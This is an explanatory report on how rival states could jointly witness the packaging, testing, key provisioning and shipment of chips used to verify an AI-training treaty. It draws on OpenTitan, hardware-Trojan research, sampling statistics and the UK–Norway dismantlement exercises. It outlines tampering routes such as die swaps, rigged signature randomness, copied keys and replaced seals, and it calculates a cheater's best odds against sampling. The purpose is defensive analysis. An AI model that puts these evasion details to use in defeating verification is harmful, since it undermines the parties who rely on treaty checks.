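# Joint witnessing by rival states of the final test, sealing and shipment of treaty verification chips

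## How a verification chip is packaged, tested and shipped, and why rivals would watch

A verification chip is a chip whose output one state relies on as evidence that another state is keeping a treaty. Suppose two rival states agree to limit the training of large AI systems, and each lets the other fit small monitoring devices in its data centres. The people who package, test and ship the chips for those devices have physical access to every one for days. Joint witnessing is a proposed safeguard in which inspectors from both states watch this work together, from the arrival of the silicon wafers at the packaging plant to the closing of the shipping container. No pair of rivals appears to have tried it with chips, so the case for it rests on how such plants work and on what states have done with other sensitive equipment.

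### What the chip does, and why a rival would distrust it

A verification chip could be used in a device that records network traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "network taps", which read and log a sample of the data that AI servers send one another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes network hardware that makes cryptographic commitments about the traffic. A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The chip would compute a commitment for each stretch of traffic and sign it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key, including inspectors, could confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody had edited it since. Later, the state that runs the data centre would have to show, inside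 a computing facility that both sides trust, which data and programs produced the traffic. If the data did not match the commitments, inspectors would know that the state's account was false.

The record can be trusted only if the signing key exists nowhere outside the chip and the chip commits to the traffic that actually crossed the wire. A state that had copied the key could sign invented records. A state that had slipped a look-alike chip into the device could make it ignore one row of servers. The monitored state has concerns too, and Baker and colleagues warn that a tap could have hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. For example, a doctored chip might hide stolen data in its own signatures. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, and an outsider who knows how the chip picks that number can recover a few bits from it. Another doctored chip might cut the network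 link when a certain pattern of traffic arrives.

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuit. *EVHA* (2022), an overview of automated chip inspection, lists uses for Trojans that include sending information to outsiders, giving them control of the device and disabling it. Software users can guard against a doctored file by computing its hash, a short fingerprint, and comparing it with the one the publisher gives. In a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation* (2019), the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang points out that hardware has no equivalent, because the check would mean taking the chip apart and inspecting every transistor and wire, which would probably ruin it. Confidence in a working chip therefore has to come largely from knowing its history, especially who has been alone with it.

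### From the wafer to the shipping container

Many chip designers own no factories. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024) describes this "fabless" model, in which outside firms do the fabrication, testing and packaging. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, gives a typical division of labour: a foundry makes and tests the wafers, a second firm packages the chips and runs the final tests at its plant, the test house, and a separate body may load the keys. Most firms that sell packaging and final testing operate outside the United States, according to *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023), so two rivals would have to negotiate the site. In a third country, neither rival would control the building, but the plant's owner and its government would also have access.

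A wafer is a thin disc of silicon that carries many copies of one circuit, each called a die. Before the wafers leave the foundry, a machine lowers fine needles onto each die's contacts and runs the wafer test. *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* explains that the number of needles and the quality of the contact limit what this test can cover. For a treaty, it matters more that the tester can also write permanent data. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes a sequence in which the tester unlocks each die with a code, burns in an identifier and writes the codes that will unlock later stages. It can then lock the die for the journey. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* specifies that a locked die runs no code and opens no test functions until someone supplies the right code, so a thief could do little with a stolen wafer.

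The foundry's own test staff could record the unlock codes, which go into each die unencrypted, and anyone with the codes could reopen the locked dies in transit. OpenTitan's security model assumes that the foundry and the test house do not collude to attack the function that proves a chip's identity. That assumption is reasonable for two commercial firms but poor for two plants under the same government. The parties could move the wafer test into the witnessed plant, but the wafers would then be protected in transit by a single unlock code common to every device.

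At the test house, machines grind the wafers thin and a diamond-edged saw cuts them into separate dies. Semiconductor Digest's *From dicing to packing*, by an executive of the packaging company Amkor, gives the finished thickness as 2 to 25 thousandths of an inch, or roughly 0.05 to 0.6 millimetres. Tracking becomes harder for inspectors at this stage, because a modest stack of wafers becomes thousands of loose dies whose identifiers can be read only electrically. Operators who load the saw and clear away the tape could remove dies or bring in others. Rejects need as much watching as good dies, because a working die labelled as a reject is a chip nobody has recorded. *SAFE-SiP* (2025), which covers multi-die packages, lists counterfeiting, overproduction, spoofing and unauthorised modification among the risks of assembly in untrusted plants.

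Next a vacuum tool lifts each die off its tape and sets it on a carrier frame or substrate, the base of the package. A bonding machine connects the die to the base with fine wires, about eleven a second in Semiconductor Digest's account, or the plant solders the die directly to the base, face down, a method called flip-chip. This step gives the test house its best opportunity to tamper. It can hardly redraw the circuit on a finished die, but it can mount a different die or hide a second one in the same package. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) sorts hardware attacks into additions and swaps, and raises the case of an addition inside a package. The test house can also change a part's configuration by bonding the wires to different pads. Quality-control staff take some units off the line and test them to destruction, so fewer units come out than go in, and someone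 has to account for each missing one.

The plant then closes the package by hardening liquid epoxy around the die or sealing a ceramic or metal cap over it. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* (2025) describes machines that fill the gap under the die with epoxy and fix a metal lid on top to carry off heat. After this, nobody can see the die without X-raying the package or cutting it open. A laser marks the outside with a date code and a reference to the wafer and assembly lots (batches of chips that the plant processes and counts together), but another plant could put the same mark on a different part.

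According to Semiconductor Digest, the whole process takes up to 150 steps and two to five days. That article dates from when tin-lead solder was standard, and complicated modern packages may well take longer. Intel describes hundreds of steps, in plants with floors as large as five football pitches. Even a two-day process would require both states to have inspectors on every shift.

Some makers then run burn-in, which subjects the chips to high voltage and heat so that weak ones fail in the plant rather than in use. Packaged chips are easy to handle, so an oven operator could swap one for a look-alike in seconds.

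Final test is the electrical test of each finished, packaged chip before it ships. The test machine connects through the chip's ordinary pins and checks much more than the needles did: every logic block, power consumption, timing, and behaviour at different temperatures and voltages. Whoever controls the test program decides what counts as a pass. Reading the program also reveals a good deal about how the chip works, which its designers may want to keep from a visiting rival. Even an honest test can miss malicious logic. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) cites earlier research showing that an attacker can design such logic to activate only in rare internal states. The chip is also exposed during testing. In OpenTitan's unlocked test state, for example, the debug functions work and a tester can reach the memory through a back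 door.

Once a chip has passed, the tester makes a one-way change to its permanent memory that puts it into a production state, with the debug and test functions shut off. On OpenTitan this has to happen before the chip gets its keys, because certain root secrets can't be loaded while the test functions are open. If a customer returns a faulty OpenTitan chip, a code unique to that chip can reopen debugging, but only after the hardware has erased the owner's data, and in a state where the old keys can no longer be derived. OpenTitan also has a variant of the production state in which debugging can't be reopened. A treaty would probably call for this variant, although it would mean that no one could ever use the maker's own tools to examine a suspect chip from the inside.

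Provisioning gives each chip its secret key and records the matching public key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, for another open design, describes the sequence as if it all took place at final test. OpenTitan supports two methods:

- **Injection.** A server on the factory floor generates the secrets, encrypts them and sends them into the chip. That server has held the key, so somebody could have kept a copy.
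- **Self-generation.** The chip makes its secrets from its own source of randomness and exports only the public key, for which the server signs a certificate. No outside copy need ever exist, but both sides now have to trust the chip's randomness.

Neither method protects the register of public keys. If a clerk entered the key of a substitute chip, that chip would pass every later check.

Workers pack the chips into trays, tubes or tape and load them for transport, which also gives drivers, warehouse staff and customs officers access to them. Schneier (2019), in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, recalls that the US National Security Agency exploited the shipping process to subvert Cisco routers on their way to a Syrian telephone company. A provisioned key gives some protection, because on arrival an inspector can send the chip a random number, ask for a signature and check it against the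 register. This check catches a substitute that lacks the key, but not a counterfeit with a copied key.

After the chip leaves its shipping container, someone must still solder it to a circuit board before the device goes into a data centre. Margin Research shows an example by the engineer Trammell Hudson in which an implant replaces a tiny component on a server's motherboard. A doctored board could feed false traffic to a genuine chip.

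### Two assurances that pull against each other

In a witnessed packaging run, the host is the state where the work is done, and the visiting inspectors come from the other side. The visitors need authentication, which is assurance that the equipment is genuine and does what the parties agreed, and the host needs certification, which is assurance that the equipment is safe and leaks none of the host's secrets. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, reduces both to one test, that the equipment has the agreed functions and no others. The terms come from nuclear arms control, where usage varies slightly. PNNL, the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, notes that American usage applies "authentication" to equipment, while the International Atomic Energy Agency applies it to data.

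In the simplest arrangement, the host owns both the test house and the data centre that the chip will monitor. If the visitors take a finished chip to their own laboratory for a day, the host cannot be sure that they have returned the same chip, or that it has no new way to send out the host's data. If the host then spends a day alone with the chip before plugging it in, the visitors cannot be sure that it still reports truthfully. Another day in the visitors' laboratory would raise the host's doubts again.

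MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) write in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that both parties will insist on having "the last private inspection". For the same reason, Brotz treats equipment as provided by whichever party last had sole control of it, even if that party bought it off the shelf. Using a neutral supplier therefore doesn't solve the problem if one side takes delivery alone.

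MacArthur and colleagues list the design principles that each side would want, and the two lists are nearly the same: simple modules, open documentation, parts that an inspector can examine, and features that reveal tampering. Each side also refuses "black boxes" from the other, meaning any element that it does not fully understand. But the two sides cannot both have the equipment to themselves. The host starts with an advantage because the work happens in its building, where visitors find it very hard to keep track of an item. Visitors therefore care a lot about seals and tamper-indicating enclosures. MacArthur and colleagues see two restraints on the host. Most such treaties are reciprocal, so today's host is a visitor next time, and either party can veto equipment that does not satisfy it. The veto is probably the stronger restraint for chips, at least before any are in service.

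Joint custody means storing and handling items so that neither side can reach them without the other's presence or knowledge. It supports a chain of custody, the unbroken record of where an item has been and who could reach it. For nuclear warheads, the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* describes chain of custody as a way to be confident that what emerges from dismantlement came from the object that inspectors authenticated at the start. The equivalent for chips is confidence that the die inside each shipped package came from a wafer that both sides saw arrive.

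MacArthur and colleagues propose another way to deal with the last private inspection, for equipment that exists in several identical copies. The host certifies all the copies, and the visitors then pick one at random to use and another to take home and dismantle. The idea suits chips well because they come in thousands of nominally identical copies, though how much a sample can prove about the rest depends on the numbers involved.

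Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, insists that both assurances apply to the whole measurement system, not only its hardware. On a packaging line, they therefore have to cover the test machine, its program and the provisioning server as well as the chip. If visitors watched every die but let the host bring its own provisioning server, the host could handle the keys unobserved.

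### Where the watching starts and stops

Joint witnessing here begins when the wafers reach the test house and the two teams check their seals and identifiers against the foundry's records. It ends when both teams close the shipping container and record the seal numbers. Between those moments, no chip, reject, sample or key should be where only one team can see it. The same building may hold other customers' products and the maker's own process secrets, so the host will want managed access, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as letting uncleared people into sensitive areas under an agreed procedure.

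Joint witnessing of packaging, testing and shipment does not cover chip design or fabrication. Someone at the design house or the foundry could insert a Trojan before the first inspector arrived. It would then be on every die, and both teams could watch a faultless packaging run without detecting it. Harack and colleagues judge it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, except perhaps with methods that destroy it. They add that monitoring devices mostly do not need leading-edge chips, so the parties could run older production lines together. Without an arrangement like that, the two sides would need another reason to trust the wafers, such as a jointly agreed design and a comparison of sampled dies against it.

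## What watching, testing and sampling can prove about a batch of chips

A state that accepts a batch of verification chips accepts four claims: that the right dies entered the packaging line, that nobody swapped or added anything on the line, that the chips work as specified, and that they do nothing else. Inspectors can check these claims by watching the line, running the final test, and taking some of the chips apart.

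| Claim | Watching the line | Final test | Taking a sample apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right dies entered | Good evidence that the wafers match the foundry's records | Rules out a different product, but not a close copy | Strong, if examiners have a trusted design to compare with |
| Nobody swapped or added anything | The main evidence | Weak | Strong for the chips examined; for the rest it depends on numbers |
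| The chips work as specified | Shows only that the plant ran the agreed test program | The main evidence | Adds little |
| The chips do nothing else | None | Very weak | The best available, within the limits of the microscope |

Watching gives evidence about how the chips were handled. If two attentive teams followed every tray from the wafer seals to the shipping container, the dies that left are very probably the dies that arrived. The markings on the packages add almost nothing to this evidence. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes dissolving the plastic of microSD memory cards that all advertised the same brand and capacity, and finding a wide variety of chips inside. Seals are meant to reveal tampering when nobody is watching, but researchers have defeated many kinds of seal, and Harack and colleagues consider tamper evidence very difficult to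 achieve against a state that will spend heavily to beat it.

Watching the packaging gives no evidence about the circuit, because packaging done correctly leaves the transistors and wiring on a die unchanged, including any Trojan the foundry put there.

### Why a test cannot rule out hidden functions

A test machine applies inputs to a chip and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A pass shows that the chip did the right thing on those inputs. To show that it never does anything else, the tester would have to try every input in every internal state that the chip can reach. A single 128-bit input has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all at a billion tests a second would take around 10²² years. Each additional bit of memory in the chip can also double the number of states.

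Final test is good at catching manufacturing faults because they are accidental. A broken wire usually causes wrong outputs for many inputs, so a modest set of well-chosen tests finds it. But someone who alters a chip on purpose can choose a change that affects none of the inputs a tester is likely to try, and researchers have shown altered circuits that pass their tests.

Some misbehaviour would never appear as a wrong output. If somebody has rigged the random numbers used in a chip's signatures to leak data, the signatures still verify under the public key and the test machine records a pass, so more testing of the same kind would not help.

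Designers can add circuitry that checks the rest of the chip while it runs, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that whoever alters the chip during manufacturing can alter the checker too. So a state that wants evidence about hidden functions has to inspect the silicon, and the most thorough inspection methods destroy the chip.

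### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a lot holds N chips and somebody has altered k of them. Examiners pick n chips at random and take them apart. Assume for now that they recognise every altered chip they open.

Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The examiners can choose their sample in C(N, n) ways, all equally likely. They miss every altered chip only if all n come from the N − k sound ones, and there are C(N − k, n) ways for that to happen. So:

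**chance of missing every altered chip = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)**

With one altered chip, the formula reduces to (N − n)/N, the share of the lot that nobody opened. For a lot of 1,000 and a sample of 50, that is 950/1,000, so the examiners miss the altered chip 95% of the time. With fifty altered chips, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 950/1,000 × 949/999 × 948/998 and so on for fifty factors, or about 7%.

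| Altered chips in a lot of 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 50 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950 |
| 2 | 90% | 777 |
| 10 | 60% | 258 |
| 20 | 35% | 138 |
| 50 | 7% | 57 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 29 |

To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered chip in a lot of 1,000, the examiners must destroy 950 chips, and there is still a 5% chance that the altered chip is among the 50 they ship. For a lot of 100,000 with 50 altered chips, *TPAD* (2015), a paper on protecting chips against Trojans, gives a figure of 8% for the share that examiners must destroy to have a 99% chance of detection (the formula above gives nearer 9%). With one altered chip, they would have to destroy 99% of the lot.

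The sample size needed to catch an altered chip depends much more on the share of chips altered than on the size of the lot. If 5% are altered, a sample of 57 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one in a lot of 1,000, and a sample of 59 is enough for a lot of any size. For the same 95% chance, the sample needed is roughly three divided by the share of altered chips. If 1% are altered, that is about 300, whether the lot holds a hundred thousand chips or a million.

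Sampling therefore suffices when cheating needs many chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies this argument to the AI chips themselves, saying that inspectors need to examine only enough of them to catch at least one from each large training run. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same reasoning for nuclear material. It bases its sample sizes on the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to add up to a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb. Its formula is an approximation, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact method never reduces the sample by more than three items in the cases that matter for safeguards.

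The number of verification chips a cheat must alter depends on the goal. To hide a large training run, the monitored state would have to blind every device that the run's traffic crosses. If that meant altering 100 chips in a lot of 1,000, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one of them. A spy might need only one. Harack and colleagues give the example of a single modified device that lets an outsider into a protected group of AI chips, where it could reach large amounts of unencrypted data. They judge it infeasible to guard against such a device by inspecting finished hardware. Sampling is therefore far more reassuring to a state that fears hidden training than to one that fears a bug in its own data centre. It is less reassuring about hidden training at a site with only a few monitoring devices, where blinding one or two might be enough to hide a violation.

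The formula also shows how sampling and watching complement each other. A single competent examination can find a Trojan that the foundry prints on every die, because every chip in the lot carries it. A sample will almost certainly miss a single chip swapped at the test house, so only watching helps against that kind of tampering.

The mask a foundry uses to print small chips usually carries many copies of the die, and somebody could alter only one. With a hundred copies to a mask, about 1% of the dies would carry the change, and examiners would need 258 chips from a lot of 1,000.

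### Committing to the lot before the draw

All these numbers assume that the maker could not tell which chips the examiners would open. If he knew in advance, he could put sound chips in those positions, and the chance of missing fifty altered chips would rise from 7% to 100%. So nobody draws the sample until the maker has finished the lot and committed to a list of every chip in it, with identifiers and public keys. The chosen chips then leave the maker's hands at once, in front of both teams.

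The list has to cover every chip that exists. If the plant made 1,020 chips and listed 1,000, the draw gives no information about the other 20, which is one reason to count the rejects.

In several verification proposals, one side picks a sample and the other must produce it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* suggests that inspectors name a random sample of AI chips by their unique identifiers and that the data centre's operator then give access to exactly those. Harack and colleagues describe a digital version, in which a state commits to many pieces of data and the other side then picks a small fraction for it to reveal. Treaties have long used random selection, which protects both sides against a prepared sample.

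Neither side should draw the sample alone. In one fair method, each team writes down a secret random number and gives the other a cryptographic commitment to it. After exchanging commitments, the teams reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which chips are drawn. The result is random if either number is truly random, and neither team can change its number after seeing the other's. A team could refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the likely outcome, so the rules should void the whole lot in that case.

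Both states can draw from the same tray, which extends MacArthur and colleagues' idea of picking one copy to use and another to dismantle. From a lot of 1,000 chips in numbered positions, for example, 50 might be drawn for the visitors' laboratory and 50 for the host's. The rest would go to a joint store, from which a further draw assigns chips to devices. Each side relies only on its own sample, because a state that had altered some of the chips could not be trusted to report it. Chips sent to either laboratory never come back, which avoids the dispute over the last private inspection.

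The teams would have to remove the taken-home chips' public keys from the register during the draw, in case a laboratory extracts a working key from one of them.

Randomly choosing which chips to use also gives some protection that doesn't depend on opening any. A cheat usually needs an altered chip to reach a particular place. If a sensitive site needs ten chips from the batch of 1,000, a single altered chip has a 1% chance of ending up there. Altering more chips raises the chance that one gets there, but it also makes the visitors' sample of 50 more likely to include one. The cheat does best by altering about 18 chips, which gives him about a 7% chance of getting at least one into the site without discovery.

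If the site needs 100 chips, the cheater's best chance of success rises to about 40%. If every chip outside the visitors' sample goes into use at sites that matter to him, altering one chip is enough for him to succeed 95% of the time. The parties should therefore make many more chips than they need. Simple chips are cheap to make in bulk, but microscope time for the sample is scarce.

### What the examiners compare a chip with

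Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, divide the work of recovering a circuit from a chip into five stages:

1. Technicians remove the package, usually with acid, and strip the die one layer at a time by etching, polishing or ion beam. They often cut through one copy first to learn how thick each layer is.
2. A scanning electron microscope photographs each exposed layer in small overlapping tiles.
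3. Software joins the tiles into one picture per layer and lines up the layers.
4. Image-recognition software marks the wires, the transistors and the connections between layers.
5. Software converts the marked images into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them.

The examiners then need something to compare the result with. Many detection methods use a "golden" chip that everyone believes to be sound, but in a treaty nobody has one. If the examiners choose a reference chip from the same lot, the comparison shows only whether the chips differ from one another, so it would miss a change that the foundry made on every die.

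Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with warheads. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, mention one solution, taking a warhead at random from its delivery system under inspectors' supervision. This helps because a state presumably keeps real warheads on its missiles. A chip made only to satisfy a treaty offers no similar assurance, because its maker doesn't otherwise depend on it.

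The reference therefore has to be a design that both sides trust. The most convenient form is the layout file, which describes the shapes on each layer, because examiners can compare it with their images shape by shape. Someone must also check that the layout implements the circuit the two sides reviewed. Baker and colleagues list one version of this task, deciding whether a scan of a chip matches the code that describes its logic, as an open research problem. If the parties kept the design secret from each other, the visitors would take 50 chips home without knowing what they should find.

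How well the comparison works depends heavily on the chip's generation, which engineers label in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and denser chips. Karadağ and colleagues surveyed papers on recovering circuits from silicon, 40 of which disclosed the chip's generation. Nearly all of those 40 dealt with chips between 180 and 28 nm, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Four dealt with the next type of transistor, used at 22 nm and below, and none with the type that manufacturers began using around 2022. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current generations. Governments may be able to do more than the published work shows, since the necessary equipment costs millions of dollars and is used mainly for national security work, much of which is presumably unpublished. But a treaty can't rest on unpublished methods, because each side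 would have to take the other's results on trust.

Published results for older chips need some caution too. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the main findings from all 30 sets of code and data that researchers had released, and succeeded with seven. Recognition software that works on one chip often fails on another, and they expect people will always have to correct its output by hand.

The value of a sample depends on how often examiners recognise an altered chip and how often they wrongly flag a sound one. The survey doesn't give these rates because it focuses on recovering whole circuits and leaves out papers on detecting particular Trojans. In any case, rates measured on one generation of chip with one microscope would not apply to a different generation or microscope, so the parties would need to run trials on their own chip, with deliberate changes that the examiners did not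 know about.

Suppose a lot of 1,000 chips contains 50 altered ones and examiners open a sample of 50. If they recognise every altered chip they open, the chance that they find none is 7%. If they recognise only half, it rises to about 28%. If they wrongly flag 1 sound chip in 100, a sample of 50 from a lot with no altered chips has about a 40% chance of producing at least one false accusation.

False alarms are likely because preparing the chips for imaging can introduce flaws. According to Karadağ and colleagues, dust can hide features, uneven polishing distorts the picture or removes part of a layer, and thin, closely spaced wires are easy to confuse. The foundry also adds harmless filler shapes that may not be in the design file. Examiners can settle most doubts by opening more chips and looking at the same spot, since an oddity that appears on all of them came from the foundry.

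If an unexpected feature appears on only one chip, it is harder for the examiners to explain, since it could be dirt or an alteration to that chip alone. They can't go back to a layer they have already polished away. Karadağ and colleagues note that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, but that method assumes the samples are identical, which is what the examiners are trying to establish.

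Some changes may be too subtle for watching, testing or sampling to detect. Huang describes Trojans that alter only the chemical doping of transistors, not their shape, and he considers them invisible to electron microscopes. If the microscope can't show a change, a bigger sample doesn't help. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* says advanced imaging could find such Trojans in theory, but that this is extremely difficult in practice, especially on large modern designs.

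### Checking chips without destroying them

Inspectors would not need to sample if they could examine every chip without making it unusable. In an Oxford report, Harack and colleagues doubt that even a state with extensive resources could do this for advanced chips, because they know of no non-destructive technique that can image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so testing dozens gives no guarantee about the next one. Random sampling can only make it unlikely that many bad chips escape detection. Harack and colleagues use these limits to argue for building such chips cooperatively.

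X-rays come closest to overturning this view. In ptychography, a computer reconstructs an image of a chip from the way it scatters a very bright, orderly X-ray beam. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) reports that Holler and colleagues imaged chips from the 22 nm generation at 14.6 nm resolution. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports that a related method reached 18.9 nm on 16 nm chips.

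The resolution is impressive, but covering a whole die is difficult. A die five millimetres on a side, scanned at 20 nm, has more than 60 billion points in each layer. The beam also normally comes from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Huang points out that a chip sent to one passes through other people's hands in both directions, so the owner cannot be sure that the same chip comes back.

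Laboratory X-ray machines avoid the journey but show less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes one that resolves features of 160 nm, which might be enough for the coarser wiring of an old-generation chip. Most commercial tools resolve 300 nm to 1 micrometre. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) describes another laboratory method, in which the chip stops working during preparation. The paper calls the method non-destructive because the measurement can be repeated, but a treaty inspector would have to count the chip as destroyed.

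Inspectors could still X-ray every unit with ordinary machines, which show the size of the die and the position of the bond wires but very little of the circuit. A die of the wrong size, or wiring that the agreed package doesn't have, would be evidence of a swap or an addition on the line.

Infrared light gives a better view for little money. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths above about 1,000 nm, and Huang photographed working chips through their backs with lightly modified digital cameras and infrared lamps. The finest image he shows has about 1.1 micrometres per pixel, near the limit for that light. He could identify memory blocks, input and output circuits and regions of logic, but not individual logic gates, which are only about 0.8 micrometres tall on a 28 nm chip. The method also needs a package that leaves the back of the silicon bare, so the parties would have to choose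 such a package at the start.

Huang proposes to combine the photographs with self-tests. The chip's designers would build a self-test that mixes in information from the chip's normal running, so that faking the right answer would take a lot of extra circuitry. The photograph would then show whether circuitry of that size had been added. He roughly calculates that on a 28 nm chip, mixing in only a few bits of this information would force a faker to add several square micrometres of circuitry, enough to change how the region reflects light. He has not shown this with a real Trojan. If it works, inspectors could check every chip in a lot, and check it again after installation, so a single altered chip would no longer be almost certain to escape detection. Huang adds that the method works best with an open design, because otherwise inspectors don't know what the photograph should show.

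Measuring a chip's power use or other emissions also leaves it intact. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* puts the detection limit of such methods at Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the design. In a chip with ten million gates, a Trojan of fewer than about a thousand gates would go unnoticed. *Near-Field Microwave Sensing for Chip-Level Tamper Detection* identifies noise as a weakness of existing techniques. These measurements can help find a chip that differs from the rest of its lot, but without a trusted reference they cannot reveal the same change made to every chip.

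Harack and colleagues make an exception for simpler chips, because examiners can reliably image single-layer chips from much older generations. Kütt and Glaser built a device for checking nuclear warheads around the 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors, whereas modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts have reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs of the die and built a working copy from separate transistors. Its age also helps, since nobody in the 1970s could have planted a back door for an inspection system that did not yet exist.

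A 6502 is too slow to serve as a verification chip. Kütt and Glaser's 6502-based device takes about 50 microseconds to record one radiation event, and in that time a 100-gigabit network link carries five million bits. A chip that can keep up with such a link will be far more complex than a 6502, though still much simpler than an AI processor. Harack and colleagues expect chips simple enough for direct inspection to perform worse than advanced ones, and call for research into how complex a chip can be while inspectors can still check it after manufacture.

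## The UK–Norway exercises and the jointly built information barrier

Between 2008 and 2010, the United Kingdom and Norway rehearsed something close to a witnessed packaging run, with a mock nuclear bomb in place of the chips. Inspectors from one state followed the mock bomb through the other state's plant for several days, while the hosts took it apart and tried not to reveal any secrets. The two states also designed and built a measuring instrument together, because neither could expect the other to rely on one it had not helped build. No other published trial comes closer to joint witnessing, although the two states are allies and the bomb was not real.

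### How the exercises came about

At a 2005 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UK government offered to work with other governments on ways to verify nuclear disarmament. In a paper for the next such conference, Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) trace their project to contacts in late 2006 between the UK Ministry of Defence, Norway's radiation protection authority and VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that studies verification. Work began in 2007, when four Norwegian laboratories met staff from the ministry and from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds and dismantles British warheads. No state with nuclear weapons had tried such research before with a state that had none.

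The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, so the Norwegians could not go near a real warhead or learn how one is made. The partners therefore swapped roles, with Norway playing "Torland", a state with nuclear weapons, and the UK playing "Luvania", a state without them. The first exercises took place in Norway, in a mock weapons plant that the planners put together from generic parts. The mock bomb used cobalt-60 as its radioactive material.

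Hoibraten (2011), in *UK Norway Vertic Collaboration*, says the partners decided to begin with one warhead out of many because they considered that the "easiest" task. In the exercise scenario, Torland had ten "Odin" bombs left and invited Luvania to verify the dismantling of one. Luvania had nothing to dismantle, so Torland would never get a return visit. The scenario therefore lacked reciprocity, which MacArthur and colleagues count among the restraints on a host.

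The British team visited in December 2008 to learn the layout and negotiate what it could do, then returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantling. The job would be complete when the bomb's core, known as the pit, was in a monitored store.

### What the inspectors did in June 2009

Torland, the host, controlled almost everything the inspectors touched. It asked each inspector for a short CV in advance and checked their identities whenever they passed from the low-security area into the high-security one. Inspectors handed over phones and watches, went through a metal-detector search and, at least in the script, changed into clothes that Torland provided. Escorts and guards went with them, covers hid sensitive objects, and floor markings showed where inspectors could not go. They wrote with Torland's pens in Torland's numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read at the exit.

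Torland also supplied every instrument used inside the plant. Its staff took the measurements and applied the seals while the inspectors supervised, and the two sides held the data jointly until Torland released it. The inspectors could work more freely only at an "Inspector Station" in the low-security area, where they could use their own computers.

They first swept the rooms with hand-held gamma and neutron detectors to establish that they were empty. Using both made it harder to hide a source, because shielding that works well against one kind of radiation tends to work badly against the other. They then put tags and seals on the inside of the rooms so that nobody could carry material out by an unwatched route. After that, they measured every person, tool and container that entered or left, except the sealed containers that Torland had declared to hold the bomb or its parts. They swept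 the rooms again after the dismantling.

The seals came from Torland, which could in principle have replaced a broken one with an identical copy. To guard against this, the inspectors mixed glitter into an adhesive, applied it to each seal shortly before use and photographed the random pattern. Later they photographed it again, took the pictures back to their station and flicked between the two versions on their own software, so that any difference would stand out.

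At agreed points in the dismantling, the hosts presented the radioactive core in a closed container, using a different container each time. The jointly built instrument checked that this container held the declared material. Ordinary detectors checked that the other containers held nothing radioactive, and those containers could then leave. Every night the core went into a store that the inspectors had secured. The teams also simulated cameras covering ceilings and unused exits, where the hosts had nothing to hide.

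Some seals peeled off painted walls, and others were in places where the inspectors could hardly photograph their glitter. Applying and checking so many seals took a long time, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. Norway and the United Kingdom thought the seals might be adequate for short periods, but warned that a host with a state's resources could exploit any weakness over longer ones. The inspectors also couldn't seal tools that the hosts were about to use, and the covers over those tools might have hidden a radioactive source or a shielded box for smuggling material out.

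Torland had too few staff to guard the inspectors and help with the technical work at the same time. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. Both sides thought they had settled most questions in December, but then found that many details still needed agreement. Luvania kept asking for more than the agreed scope, and Torland became firmer. The inspectors said afterwards that they should have thought about the threats before rushing in.

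### What the two sides concluded

Luvania reported high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the declared process. Torland was satisfied that it had kept its secrets, and it called the inspectors' requests reasonable. According to Norway and the United Kingdom, both teams were confident that they had met their obligations "despite obvious weaknesses" in the verification methods and in the host's security.

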